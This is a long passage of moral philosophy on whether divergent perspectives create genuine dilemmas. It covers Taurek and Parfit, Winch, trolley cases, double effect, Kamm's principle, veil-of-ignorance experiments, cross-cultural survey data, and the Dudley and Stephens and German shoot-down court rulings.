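Taurek asks the reader to imagine persuading David to give the drug away by arguing that his death would be bad but five deaths would be far worse. David could reply, "Worse for whom?" His death would be worse for him, just as each of the five would find their own death worse, and he would not expect any of them to die for a stranger. The five might compare their combined future happiness with David's, but Taurek finds such an appeal absurd. If one stranger's future gives David no reason to die, adding four more strangers' futures does not give him one. He wrongs nobody by taking the drug, because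 nobody else has a claim on it.

Many readers will agree up to this point, but Taurek's next step is controversial. He argues that if David may choose the outcome that is best for David, then other people may take up his perspective and choose it too, unless they have a special duty to the five, such as a promise or a contract. It follows that nobody has a general duty to save the larger group. Someone who owns the drug and cares equally about all six should flip a coin to give each an even chance. Taurek would flip a coin even if the choice were between fifty people and one. He would rescue five objects from a fire rather than a sixth of equal value, because five are worth more to him. But with people, he cares about the loss *to* each of them, and none of the five stands to lose more than David does.

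Parfit accepts David's permission but denies that it extends to anyone else. He gives a simpler case. Unless someone helps, one stranger will die and another will lose an arm. If the choice were the second stranger's, he might be allowed to save his arm. On Taurek's principle, an outsider who would lose nothing either way may then save the arm and let the other man die, and Taurek says so himself. By the same principle, an outsider could relieve one stranger's slight pain and leave another in agony. Parfit replies that the second stranger had permission to save *his own* arm, which an outsider would not be doing.

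Parfit gives a similar answer to the question "Worse for whom?" Taurek thinks that anybody who prefers the worse of two outcomes is morally deficient. Since David is not deficient in preferring to live, Taurek concludes that the five deaths cannot be the worse outcome. Parfit rejects the first premise, because one can blamelessly prefer the worse outcome when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice. He adds that if no outcome were ever simply worse than another, and the only reason to prevent something were that it was worse, there would be no moral reason to prevent even a disaster that was worse for everybody.

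Taurek and Parfit also disagree about whether losses add up. According to Taurek, many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. That is true, but it leaves open whether the headaches together could be as bad as a migraine. Parfit starts with a single person, who suffers more in total from fifty headaches than from one, even though he never feels all fifty at once. If suffering can add up without being felt all at once, it is hard to see why it must all be felt by one person.

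Parfit has the stronger argument in this exchange. He shows that Taurek's principle has consequences that almost nobody will accept, but he does not explain why people may favour their own limbs. Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, notes that even many opponents of consequentialism think that denying that one ought to save the greater number goes too far.

If Parfit is right, the six people's perspectives diverge, but there is still a right answer for the nurse. David may keep his own drug, and she ought to give the hospital's supply to the five. An impartial decider faces a dilemma only if anyone can adopt David's reasons, in which case they are not agent-relative. This counts against the idea that divergence creates dilemmas, since the same agent-relative reasons that make the parties diverge leave an outsider free to save the greater number.

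### Captain Vere's verdict

David and the nurse are in different positions, so it is not very surprising that they may act differently. In 1965, the philosopher Peter Winch made the bolder claim that two people in the *same* position could rightly reach opposite decisions.

Winch's example was Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. The master-at-arms of a British warship falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor whose stammer keeps him from replying. Billy hits the man and kills him. The law prescribes death, and Captain Vere has Billy condemned although he believes him morally innocent. Winch reported that he could not have done this himself, but he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. *Values, Reasons and Perspectives* (Thomas 1997) quotes him as saying that when one person judges an act right for himself and another, in a situation that is not relevantly different, judges it wrong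 for himself, "it can be that both are correct".

Winch argued against the principle that moral judgements are *universalisable*, meaning that whatever is right for one person is right for anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances. Still, feeling sure of himself would not make a captain right if he condemned Billy out of laziness. Winch thought that a person who decides a case like Billy's finds out something about himself, namely what he can and cannot do. Hertzberg, in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, quotes Winch's remark that "the agent is his perspective". On this view, what strikes people as a reason is already part of who they are, so they do not first have a character and then select reasons to go with it.

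Thomas finds the example convincing but troubling, because he believes that moral knowledge exists. He thinks Winch left it unclear whether the two people share the same values, so he alters the example to make them agree about every value at stake. It then seems that they must also agree about what to do. If they don't, a sceptic can say that moral judgements are decisions rather than knowledge.

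His solution is to distinguish two aspects of a moral judgement. One is a belief about the values in the situation, for instance that it is terrible to hang an innocent man. Such beliefs are true or false, and people can compare them across points of view, much as they agree about colours even though colour concepts depend on human eyesight. The other is what Thomas calls a maxim, the description of the situation on which a particular agent finally acts. A maxim has to be impartially acceptable, but it is tied more closely to the agent's own viewpoint than the belief is. Two captains could therefore share all their beliefs about what matters and still act on different maxims.

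Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, argues that Winch's examples do not prove that universalisability is idle or that morality is no guide to conduct. She thinks they show that we face moral dilemmas only where moral theory gives no answer. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends Winch against those who insist that either he or Vere must have misperceived the situation. It is hard to say what either man has failed to see.

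A simpler way to resist Winch is to count a person's character among the relevant circumstances. A man who cannot bring himself to condemn Billy then differs from Vere in a way that matters, and the principle survives because it now says only that anyone just like Vere, in Vere's place, should do what Vere did. But it no longer gives much guidance to people who are not like Vere.

Neither version helps Billy much, since whether he lives depends on which captain he happens to serve under. Winch's claim is easier to accept about Sartre's student, whose choice mostly shapes his own life, though it also affects his mother's, than about a verdict on someone else's life. Winch seems to have felt a related unease. Hertzberg reports that Winch, in one of his last essays, moved away from describing moral outlooks as different "perspectives" because the word understates the seriousness of the conflicts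 between them.

### Reasonable refusals and shared evidence

T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel applied this idea to political agreement and argued that in some situations no such principles exist, because whatever the arrangement, somebody could reasonably reject it. When a few people are rich and a great many are desperately poor, the poor can reasonably refuse anything short of a very large transfer, and the rich can reasonably refuse to give up that much of what they have built their lives on.

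Whether Nagel is right depends on what "reasonably" means. If a refusal is reasonable whenever the person refusing would otherwise bear a very heavy burden, he is right, and David's case is another example. Scanlon, however, compares the objections. On his approach, the rich have no reasonable objection to a transfer if the poor would have a much stronger objection to going without it. There will then nearly always be some arrangement that no one can reasonably refuse, except perhaps where the competing objections are equally strong.

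People could also diverge in what they conclude from the evidence. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can make different beliefs rational for different people. The philosopher Gideon Rosen gave the example of a divided jury, whose members have all heard the same testimony and can disagree without any of them being unreasonable. The OpenAI employees who disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account could be another example. Roger White objected that if the evidence allowed a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, the juror might as well take a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random. Defenders of permissivism reply that people judge evidence by different standards, such as how much they fear believing something false compared with missing something true, and that a person who follows their own standards is not choosing at random.

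The OpenAI employees disagreed about how likely an attack was. There was a fact about what the account's owner would do, and one group was closer to it. Even if the defenders of permissivism are right and both groups could have been rational, the case was not a genuine dilemma, because it had an answer that was hidden from them.

### One moral theory, two opposed duties

Perspectives can also diverge when one theory gives two people conflicting duties. For example, Antigone's duty to bury her brother conflicts with Creon's duty to prevent the burial, which he must do to keep his word and preserve the peace. Either of them can fulfil their duty, but they cannot both do so. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, credits Ruth Barcan Marcus with first explicitly distinguishing such cases from dilemmas that face a single agent. He counts a case as an interpersonal conflict only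 when a single moral theory produces both duties, which excludes two enemy soldiers who follow different codes.

A moral theory that never creates a dilemma for one person can still give two people obligations that they can't both fulfill. Egoism is an obvious example, because if everyone ought to advance his own interests, and two people would each gain most from sole possession of the same piece of land, then each ought to get it. More surprisingly, McConnell argues that utilitarianism has the same problem, at least the version that judges acts by their foreseeable consequences. Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a Cabbage Patch doll for her birthday tomorrow. The only shop in town has one doll left, and neither parent knows about the other. As far as each can foresee, buying the doll is the best thing to do, so each ought to buy it.

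Sally and Frank are at odds because they lack information. If they knew everything, as utilitarians they would share the aim of making the total as good as possible, and they could settle who gets the doll by asking which child would mind more or by tossing a coin. Only the two egoists' conflict is a case of rational divergence, because their theory gives them different aims and they could know everything about each other and still be at odds.

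Such conflicts are less of a problem for a moral theory than one-agent dilemmas. The argument from "ought" implies "can" requires that one person ought to do both things, but nobody is in a position to choose both that Antigone bury her brother and that Creon stop her, so nobody has the combined duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erin Taylor has argued that neither "ought" implies "can" nor universalisability rules these conflicts out. The conflicts would be harmless if morality required people only to try, since both could try, but that view is implausible according to the encyclopedia.

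It may not be possible to eliminate conflicts between people's duties. McConnell sets out the argument that, in a world as crowded as ours, any theory that captures most of the duties we think we have will eventually produce them. A theory that required only silence and celibacy might avoid them. Taylor asks, more modestly, that a moral theory keep such conflicts to a minimum.

Alexander Dietz (2022) described a more unusual case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. A small group has a duty to save two strangers and can do it only if every member helps. One member has a duty to save her own child at the same time. The group counts as an agent because it can make choices, so the conflict is formally between two agents, the group and one of its members. But the mother has to decide whether to act as a member of the group or as a parent.

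### Whether the victim may resist

Now suppose one party proposes to kill the other. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it. That leaves open whether the person on the side track has to let it happen.

In the parallel case of David, Taurek holds that if the five attacked him and took his drug, they would be murderers, and both David and anyone who came to his aid could fight them off. The side track case differs because the five have no right to David's drug, so he would be resisting a wrong, while the bystander, on the common view, is acting permissibly.

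Still, the man on the side track has done nothing to lose his claim not to be killed, and he never agreed to die for the five. If David need not hand over a drug to save five people, it is hard to see why this man should have to accept being killed to save them. Nagel thought that constraints on harming others concern the relation between agent and victim, and Thomas also supports this view. The bystander owes the man on the side track a justification, and saving five others does not benefit that man.

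Whether he may save himself depends on how he does it. If he jams the points before the bystander reaches them, he leaves the five in a danger that he did not create. If the trolley is already coming towards him and he sends it back, he kills five people to save himself. Sending it back needs a stronger permission than the permission to save one's own life instead of five others, because it involves killing the five. Shooting the bystander falls somewhere between these two acts, since it kills one person, who is acting for good reasons. Writers on the ethics of war disagree about a similar case, in which civilians living beside a legitimate target could save themselves by shooting down the bomber.

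If jamming the points is permissible, then the bystander may turn the trolley and the victim may stop him, and whoever is quicker decides who lives. Morality then limits what each may do but doesn't determine how the case should end. Neither is in a dilemma, because neither is under two conflicting requirements.

### Whether dilemmas are cases of divergence

The same thing happens in an example traditionally attributed to Carneades. Two shipwrecked people both have good reason to want a plank that can carry only one of them. If each may try to reach it first, their perspectives diverge sharply, but neither has a duty to drown or is forced to do wrong. Cicero reports that the Stoic Hecaton gave a stricter answer. He held that the plank should go to the person whose life matters more, and that if their lives matter equally, they should settle it as if by lot. Under that rule, too, each person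 has one duty and can carry it out. Perspectives can therefore rationally diverge without creating a genuine dilemma.

Divergent perspectives do not seem to be necessary for a genuine dilemma either. Sophie's conflict arises within her own perspective, from her duty as a mother to each of her children. A defender of the thesis could reply that the children also have perspectives, and that these diverge. But the perspectives of the two drowning strangers diverge as well, and few people would blame their rescuer. Since the divergence is the same, if Sophie's case is a genuine dilemma and the rescuer's is not, the difference must lie in what the two women owe and what they have to do. Conflicts can also involve only one other party. A doctor owes a patient both the truth and protection from harm, and the truth might harm him.

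So the thesis is false as a definition of genuine dilemmas, but a weaker claim is true. When someone has duties to several people whose perspectives rationally diverge, no decision will be the one that each of them has most reason to want, and those who lose by it may object without being mistaken. Moral conflicts often arise this way, but such a conflict is a genuine dilemma only if none of the decider's duties overrides the others. The nurse with the hospital's supply of the drug probably has an overriding duty, so she can be right to save the five even if David can correctly say that her decision does him no good.

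### Choosing without knowing who one will be

If the trouble comes from people knowing which position they occupy, one remedy is to remove that knowledge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proposed a version in which the chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone. This version is easy to apply to life-and-death cases.

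Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people in danger from the trolley has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the bystander turns the trolley, and a 1/6 chance if the bystander does nothing. Anyone in that position who wants to live will choose to have it turned. The same method ranks the ways a nurse could share out a supply of the drug. One is a lottery that Jens Timmermann proposed as an alternative to a coin toss. The nurse draws one of the six names and treats that person, and if that person is one of the five, the nurse treats the other four too.

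| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Chance from behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | 5/6 (83%) |
| Draw a name | 5/6 | 1/6 | 26/36 (72%) |
| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Save the one | 0 | 1 | 1/6 (17%) |

The last column is the average of the six people's chances. For the lottery, that is (5 × 5/6 + 1/6) ÷ 6, or 26/36. The coin toss, which Taurek thought best expressed equal concern for everyone, has the third-highest average.

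The perspectives now converge, but the method gives the same result for the trolley case and for one in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Most people think that the bystander may turn the trolley but that the surgeon may not operate. Both cases involve six people, five of whom live if the one dies, so the probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6 in both. The calculation includes only the number of positions and who survives in each. Adding the decider as a seventh position, safe in either case, changes only the probabilities, to 6/7 and 2/7.

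A defender can add that if surgeons did this, people would be afraid to go to hospital, and someone behind the veil would take that into account. But then whether the operation is wrong depends on whether anyone finds out. Alternatively, the chooser might regard being cut up for his organs as a worse death than kidney failure. To reject the operation for that reason, he would have to prefer a 5/6 chance of dying of kidney failure to a 1/6 chance of being cut up. The most likely reason for such a strong preference is that he already thinks the killing is wrong, and in that case his choice behind the veil only repeats that judgement.

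Rawls himself expected people behind the veil to follow maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible, rather than use equal probabilities. In the trolley case the worst position is death either way, so maximin by itself does not favour either option. Parfit notes that Rawls would not apply maximin to individuals anyway.

The man on the side track may have a more basic complaint. He can agree that he would have chosen to have the trolley turned if he had not known where he would be standing, but object that he does know. Ronald Dworkin argued more generally, against Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If the six had actually agreed on the rule beforehand, the man would have accepted a risk in return for a better chance of survival, and he would have much less to complain about. A choice he would have made is a weaker justification than an actual agreement,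 though it does show that the rule was not designed to disadvantage him.

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tested how the exercise affects people's judgements in seven studies with 6,261 participants. Some participants first said what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then judged an ordinary version of the same case. The cases included a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities. Those who had done the exercise more often chose the option that did the most good overall. In a follow-up on scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested 414 people and then another 1,276. Thinking from behind the veil made people more likely to favour saving younger patients, and it reversed the opposition among older participants,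 who had the most to lose.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind found what looks like the opposite result. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. In one version, the group harvested trees in a computer game, where some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could concentrate on the dense fields, which produced the largest total harvest, or help the players who were worst off. People who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose help for the worst off, and more often cited fairness as their reason. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position.

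In the first set of studies, the veil led participants to favour the greatest total benefit, while in the DeepMind studies it led them to favour the people with least. These findings are compatible because the participants faced different choices. When everyone stands to lose their life, saving the most people also gives each person behind the veil the best chance of survival. When people start out unequal, a larger total can leave some of them with very little, so a chooser who might be one of them has a reason to accept a smaller total. But a designer who wanted to use the veil to choose a rule for a machine would first have to decide what the positions were and what counted as a loss, and the man on the side track and the surgeon's victim could each dispute those decisions.

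## Sacrificing one person to save others

Turning a trolley onto one man looks the same from behind the veil of ignorance as cutting up a healthy patient for his organs, yet most people would permit only the first. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have tried to state the difference, partly to find out whether such cases are dilemmas. If some principle determines when the duty to save overrides the duty not to kill, a sacrifice case has a right answer, even if a terrible one, and is not a genuine dilemma.

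### The standard cases

The trolley problem began with a tram in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver cannot stop the tram and can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot compared this driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he punishes someone for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

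Foot expected people to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to be appalled by the judge. The corruption of justice does not fully explain this difference, since we would still be horrified if a private citizen killed the innocent man and passed him off as the culprit. She also pointed out that the driver does not need anyone to die. If the man on the track found a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver would not get out and kill him, but if the judge could not hang his victim, he would have to kill him some other way.

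*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) discusses most of the other standard cases. In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give his organs, and he says no. He is in no danger unless the surgeon takes them anyway.

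In Switch, the driver of a trolley heading for five people has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. Unlike the tram driver, who kills somebody whichever way he steers, the passer-by kills nobody if he does nothing. The case tests whether the difference between killing one person and letting five die matters.

In Footbridge, the passer-by is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man whose weight would stop the trolley. To save the five, he has to push the man off. Unlike in Switch, he uses physical force on his victim and needs the victim's body to stop the trolley.

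Loop separates those two features. The side track curves back to join the main line, so if the man's body did not stop the trolley, it would kill the five from the other side. The passer-by only throws a switch, but he cannot save the five unless the trolley hits the man. Thomson thought the passer-by may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference.

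Bernard Williams added another person's decision to the problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

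### What the parties can say for themselves

In Switch, the passer-by can say that the trolley was going to kill people anyway and that he made it kill fewer. The man on the side track can answer that he never offered his life. Thomson points out that accepting the risks of track work doesn't undermine this answer, because nobody asked the workers to accept this risk, and that turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if all six were children. She concludes that the passer-by may turn it but still wrongs the man, whom he "made pay" for other people's rescue. The five have every reason to want the switch thrown, but the philosopher Frances Kamm (2013) argues in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that they have no complaint against the passer-by in particular if he walks on, because he had no duty to throw it.

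If Thomson is right that a permissible act can wrong someone, the passer-by may owe the dead man's family an apology even though he did nothing he ought not to have done. She suggested treating many of the examples that Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus discussed in the same way. Guilt and amends would then show that a person's right had given way to something stronger, not that the agent would have acted wrongly whatever he did. Switch could therefore leave moral residue without being a genuine dilemma.

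The surgeon in Transplant can also argue that one death would save five people and that his motives are equally good. The young man can object that he refused and that he has nothing to do with the patients' illnesses. The five have a claim to medical care, but not to another person's organs. Thomson tests this by supposing that the surgeon poisoned all five, hoping to inherit from them, and now repents. If they die, he will have murdered them, which gives them a terrible grievance against him, but he still may not cut up the young man to save them.

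Jim's case is unusual because the people in danger agree that he should accept. If Jim refuses, no villager has any chance of living; if he accepts and chooses at random, each has a 19 in 20 chance. Even the man he picks loses only a few minutes of life. If Jim refused, the families of the others could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented their deaths. Only Jim has a reason to refuse, because he would have to shoot a defenceless person. He faces a conflict even though the victims' perspectives do not diverge, which is further evidence that divergence is not what makes a choice a dilemma.

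### Killing and letting die

Foot explained her pair of cases by distinguishing negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. The tram driver has a negative duty to the five and another to the one. He cannot fulfil both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a negative duty to the innocent man but only a positive duty to the hostages, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. A doctor with a scarce drug is choosing between positive duties, so Foot thought, unlike Taurek, that the larger group should have it.

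Foot's distinction also protects people from blackmail. Suppose a tyrant threatens to torture five men unless we torture one. If only the total harm mattered, we would have a duty to torture the one, and anyone wicked enough could make almost any act our duty by threatening something worse. On her account we may refuse, because our duty not to torture is stricter than our duty to stop the tyrant from torturing.

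Switch is a problem for Foot's view that killing one is worse than letting five die. Like the surgeon, the passer-by must either kill one or let five die, so on this view he may not throw the switch, but most people think he may. A defender of Foot can reply that most people are wrong, as Thomson herself came to believe in 2008.

That reply leaves another problem. Kamm imagines that the driver can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that tips a large man off a bridge into its path. He has to choose between killing five people and killing one, as in the original tram case. But pressing the button seems as wrong as pushing the man by hand, so how a person is killed apparently matters even when every option involves killing.

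### The doctrine of double effect

Foot offered her distinction as a replacement for an older idea, the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists use in discussing abortion and war. In its usual form, an act with one good effect and one bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
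3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one.

Switch meets all four conditions because throwing a switch is neutral in itself, the passer-by wants only to save the five, the man's death does not help save them, and five lives outweigh one. The judge and the surgeon both fail the third condition because they need their victims in order to save the others.

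The doctrine of double effect relies on being able to tell what a person intends. Foot illustrates the difficulty with a party of cave explorers who have dynamite and whose large companion is stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind them. If they may say that they intend only to blow him out of the cave and merely foresee his death, the doctrine would permit almost anything. Its defenders have to say that some effects are too close to what a person aims at to count as side effects, but they have had trouble defining how close an effect must be.

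Foot's main counterexample avoids this problem. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would plainly be a side effect, since it does nothing to help the doctors, but they still may not make the gas. A defender could reject the gas by appealing to the fourth condition, but would then also have to forbid the tram driver from steering toward the one person, because both cases exchange one life for five.

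Loop raises the opposite difficulty. Hitting the man is the means of saving the five, so the doctrine seems to forbid turning the trolley, yet Thomson thought turning it permissible. One could say that the passer-by intends the man to be hit but does not intend his death, but the surgeon could say something similar, since he needs the young man's organs and would be delighted if he could live without them.

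### Redirecting an existing threat

In 1985, Thomson proposed that a person may save five people by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead, as long as the means do not themselves infringe an important right of that one person. She called this a "distributive exemption" from the rule that rights take priority over the general good. The passer-by in Switch meets both conditions. The surgeon does not meet the first, because the threat to his patients is organ failure and he does not save them by giving organ failure to the young man.

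The proposal also explains the gas case, because making the gas creates a new threat to the sixth patient. If lethal fumes from the building next door were already drifting towards the five, Thomson thought it would be permissible to deflect them into the sixth patient's room, although he would still die. In Footbridge, the trolley that threatened the five also ends up threatening the large man, but pushing him off a bridge would infringe his rights even if no trolley were coming. Turning a trolley onto a side track, by contrast, would not wrong the man there if it somehow missed him.

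She admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be such an exemption. It fits the cases, but it does little to explain to a victim why dying from new fumes is worse than dying from redirected ones. In one of her own variants, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and has promised that no trolley will ever come down it. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley onto the one patient eating there, and she was surprised when some people told her that he may.

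Another problem is that an act may be permissible even if it doesn't redirect an existing threat. Kamm supposes that nobody can divert the trolley but that the five are sitting on a large turntable. A bystander can swing them out of the way, but their weight will then start a rockslide that kills somebody else. Turning the five still seems permissible to her, even though it creates a new threat.

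### Kamm's principle

Roughly, Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm permits an act that kills one person if his death results from the greater good itself or from something that amounts to part of that good. It forbids the act if his death is a mere means to that good or results directly from such a means.

Kamm's principle depends on the difference between causing a good and amounting to it. When nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away from them amounts to their being safe and does not cause it. The man on the side track therefore dies from something that is part of the rescue. Suppose instead that the bystander stops the trolley with a bomb and a flying fragment kills a man nearby. The explosion causes the rescue but is not part of it, so the principle forbids the bomb. The principle permits the turntable rescue because the five people's presence in a safe place sets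 off the rocks.

Loop passes for a subtler reason. Turning the trolley frees the five from the threat they originally faced, but it also creates a new one, because the trolley will return to them along the loop unless the man's body stops it. The collision with the man therefore protects a rescue that has already begun, whereas in Footbridge nothing has been achieved until the trolley hits the man.

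This table compares the verdicts. The common judgement on the turntable is Kamm's own; Foot or Thomson reported the others.

| Case | Common judgement | Killing v. letting die | Double effect | Redirecting | Kamm's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | May | May | May | May | May |
| Framed man | May not | May not | May not | May not | May not |
| Switch | May | May not | May | May | May |
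| Loop | May | May not | May not | May | May |
| Footbridge | May not | May not | May not | May not | May not |
| Transplant | May not | May not | May not | May not | May not |
| Gas | May not | May not | May | May not | May not |
| Turntable | May | May not | May | May not | May |

Kamm's principle matches every row, but she went on to describe a case that it gets wrong. A trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five. If a bystander turns the trolley away, it will kill one man and also press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible, but the principle appears to forbid it, because while the tractor is still coming, the trolley's moving away is neither the five people's safety nor part of it.

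Kamm acknowledges that principles are usually developed this way. Someone proposes a principle to fit some cases, someone else finds a new case, and the principle is revised. The result may reflect a real moral distinction, and Kamm suggests that it is the one between substituting one person for others and subordinating him to them. The principle may also just describe her own reactions precisely. The man who would be hit by the bomb fragment has as much to lose as the man on the side track, and it is hard to believe that the difference between causing a rescue and being part of one could justify his survival to the five who die for it.

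### Denying that there is a difference

A consequentialist can avoid all of this by counting the lives and acting in every case in the table, provided that nothing else of value is at stake. This is the simplest theory, but its answer about Transplant is awkward. The consequentialist can reply again that such operations would make people afraid of hospitals, but Williams observes that claims about such remote effects are often so implausible that people would reject them if they didn't support a respectable conclusion.

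Williams's deeper objection is that if only outcomes matter, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Jim must count twenty killings by Pedro just as he would count twenty deaths in a flood. This ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what *he* does, and it lets other people's projects determine how a person must act, however deeply he is committed to something else. Williams sees this as an attack on a person's integrity, in the literal sense of being one whole person who acts from his own convictions.

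The objection is strongest in Williams's other example. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological warfare. Someone offers him a job researching it and tells him that if he declines, a more zealous man will take the post. By a utilitarian calculation, George should accept, but Williams thinks that is wrong. He is much less sure about Jim. He supposes that the utilitarian is "probably right" that Jim should shoot, but he doubts that the answer is obvious and denies that anyone can find it just by asking the utilitarian's questions. He thinks a proper discussion has to start from the difference between Jim's killing someone and Pedro's doing so.

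That concession matters because Jim's case is the one in which all the victims' interests favor the same choice. If Jim refused, he would avoid killing anyone, but nineteen people who could have lived would die. Some utilitarians call his reluctance squeamish, but Williams replies that this begs the question. To Jim, the feeling expresses a belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and he has to decide whether that belief is true, not weigh the feeling against nineteen lives as if it were just an unpleasant sensation.

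### What people judge

Thomson reported that everybody she asked said the tram driver may turn and that nobody may push the large man. Larger samples are less unanimous. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who tried Switch, Loop and Footbridge on the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. The averages across countries were:

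| Case | Chose to sacrifice the one |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

The three cases ranked in the same order of support in every country, but the level of support varied considerably. It was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who depend on lifelong relationships are more careful not to seem willing to sacrifice someone. The participants were volunteers, and among the roughly 20,000 who gave demographic information, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The 51% support for Footbridge is therefore not a reliable estimate for any country's population.

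Later findings are broadly similar. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Bago and colleagues in 45 countries with similar results, and Gold's 2023 review of 14 cross-cultural studies, which found mixed evidence on differences between cultures. The 2025 study asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they would be to act. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, and it made no difference whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch, but the two groups hardly differed over pushing. An earlier comparison by Ahlenius and Tännsjö found a wider gap, with 81% of American and 52% of Chinese participants prepared to act in Switch, and 39% and 22% in Footbridge. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance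 of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so approval is not confined to industrial societies.

Philosophers are more opposed to pushing than the website's visitors are. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran among academic philosophers, about 63% favoured turning the trolley in Switch and 13% opposed it. In Footbridge, 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% opposed it. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

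The agreement about the order is good evidence that philosophers did not invent the difference between Switch and Footbridge, but weaker evidence about what the difference is. In the 42-country data, support falls by 9 points from Switch to Loop, where the victim is used as a means, and by another 21 from Loop to Footbridge, where the agent also has to push him. Much of the reluctance may therefore be about physical force. If so, it gives little support to Kamm, who thinks that tipping the man off with a machine is just as bad as pushing him, and consequentialists can argue that people are mistaking an aversion to pushing for a moral principle.

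Agreement about an answer does not prove it correct, though a theory that contradicts what four-fifths of people believe needs a good explanation of why they are wrong. These surveys also cannot show whether a case is a genuine dilemma. Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the picture *should* do and offered two choices. Participants could have picked the same option whether they thought turning the trolley was obligatory, thought it was merely permissible, or thought the man would do wrong either way.

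### Two court decisions

Courts have had to rule on real sacrifices. In July 1884 Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, another sailor named Brooks and a boy of seventeen, Richard Parker, were adrift in an open boat after losing their yacht. Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, who was too weak to resist, and the three men ate him. A ship picked them up four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that the boy was likely to have died before them. It also found, in the passage Michigan State University reproduces, "no greater necessity" for killing him than for killing any of the men.

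In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the England and Wales High Court held that killing Parker was murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, concluded from the old authorities that necessity excuses killing only in self-defence against an attacker. Parker had threatened no one. English law did not even excuse a starving man for stealing food, so it could hardly excuse him for killing. Coleridge rejected Francis Bacon's opinion that a shipwrecked man may push another off a plank to save himself.

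He also gave reasons that do not depend on precedent. A ship might have appeared the next day, or never, and in either case the killing would have achieved nothing. The person who decides that a killing is necessary also benefits from it, and there is no agreed measure of the value of lives to restrain him. The men had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting". The objection about self-interest is strong against Dudley and Stephens, but it does not apply to Jim or to the passer-by at the switch, who gain nothing. Drawing lots would have answered part of it. Foot, discussing the case, thought it would be better to save some than none if all would certainly die otherwise, though she noted that such certainty hardly ever exists.

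Coleridge acknowledged that judges must often "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves". He left any leniency to the Crown. The men escaped the death sentence and served six months in prison, according to e-lawresources' *R v Dudley and Stephens*.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany's parliament passed a law allowing the air force to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use to kill people, if force was the only way to avert the danger. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck this down. It held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in such an emergency. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others.

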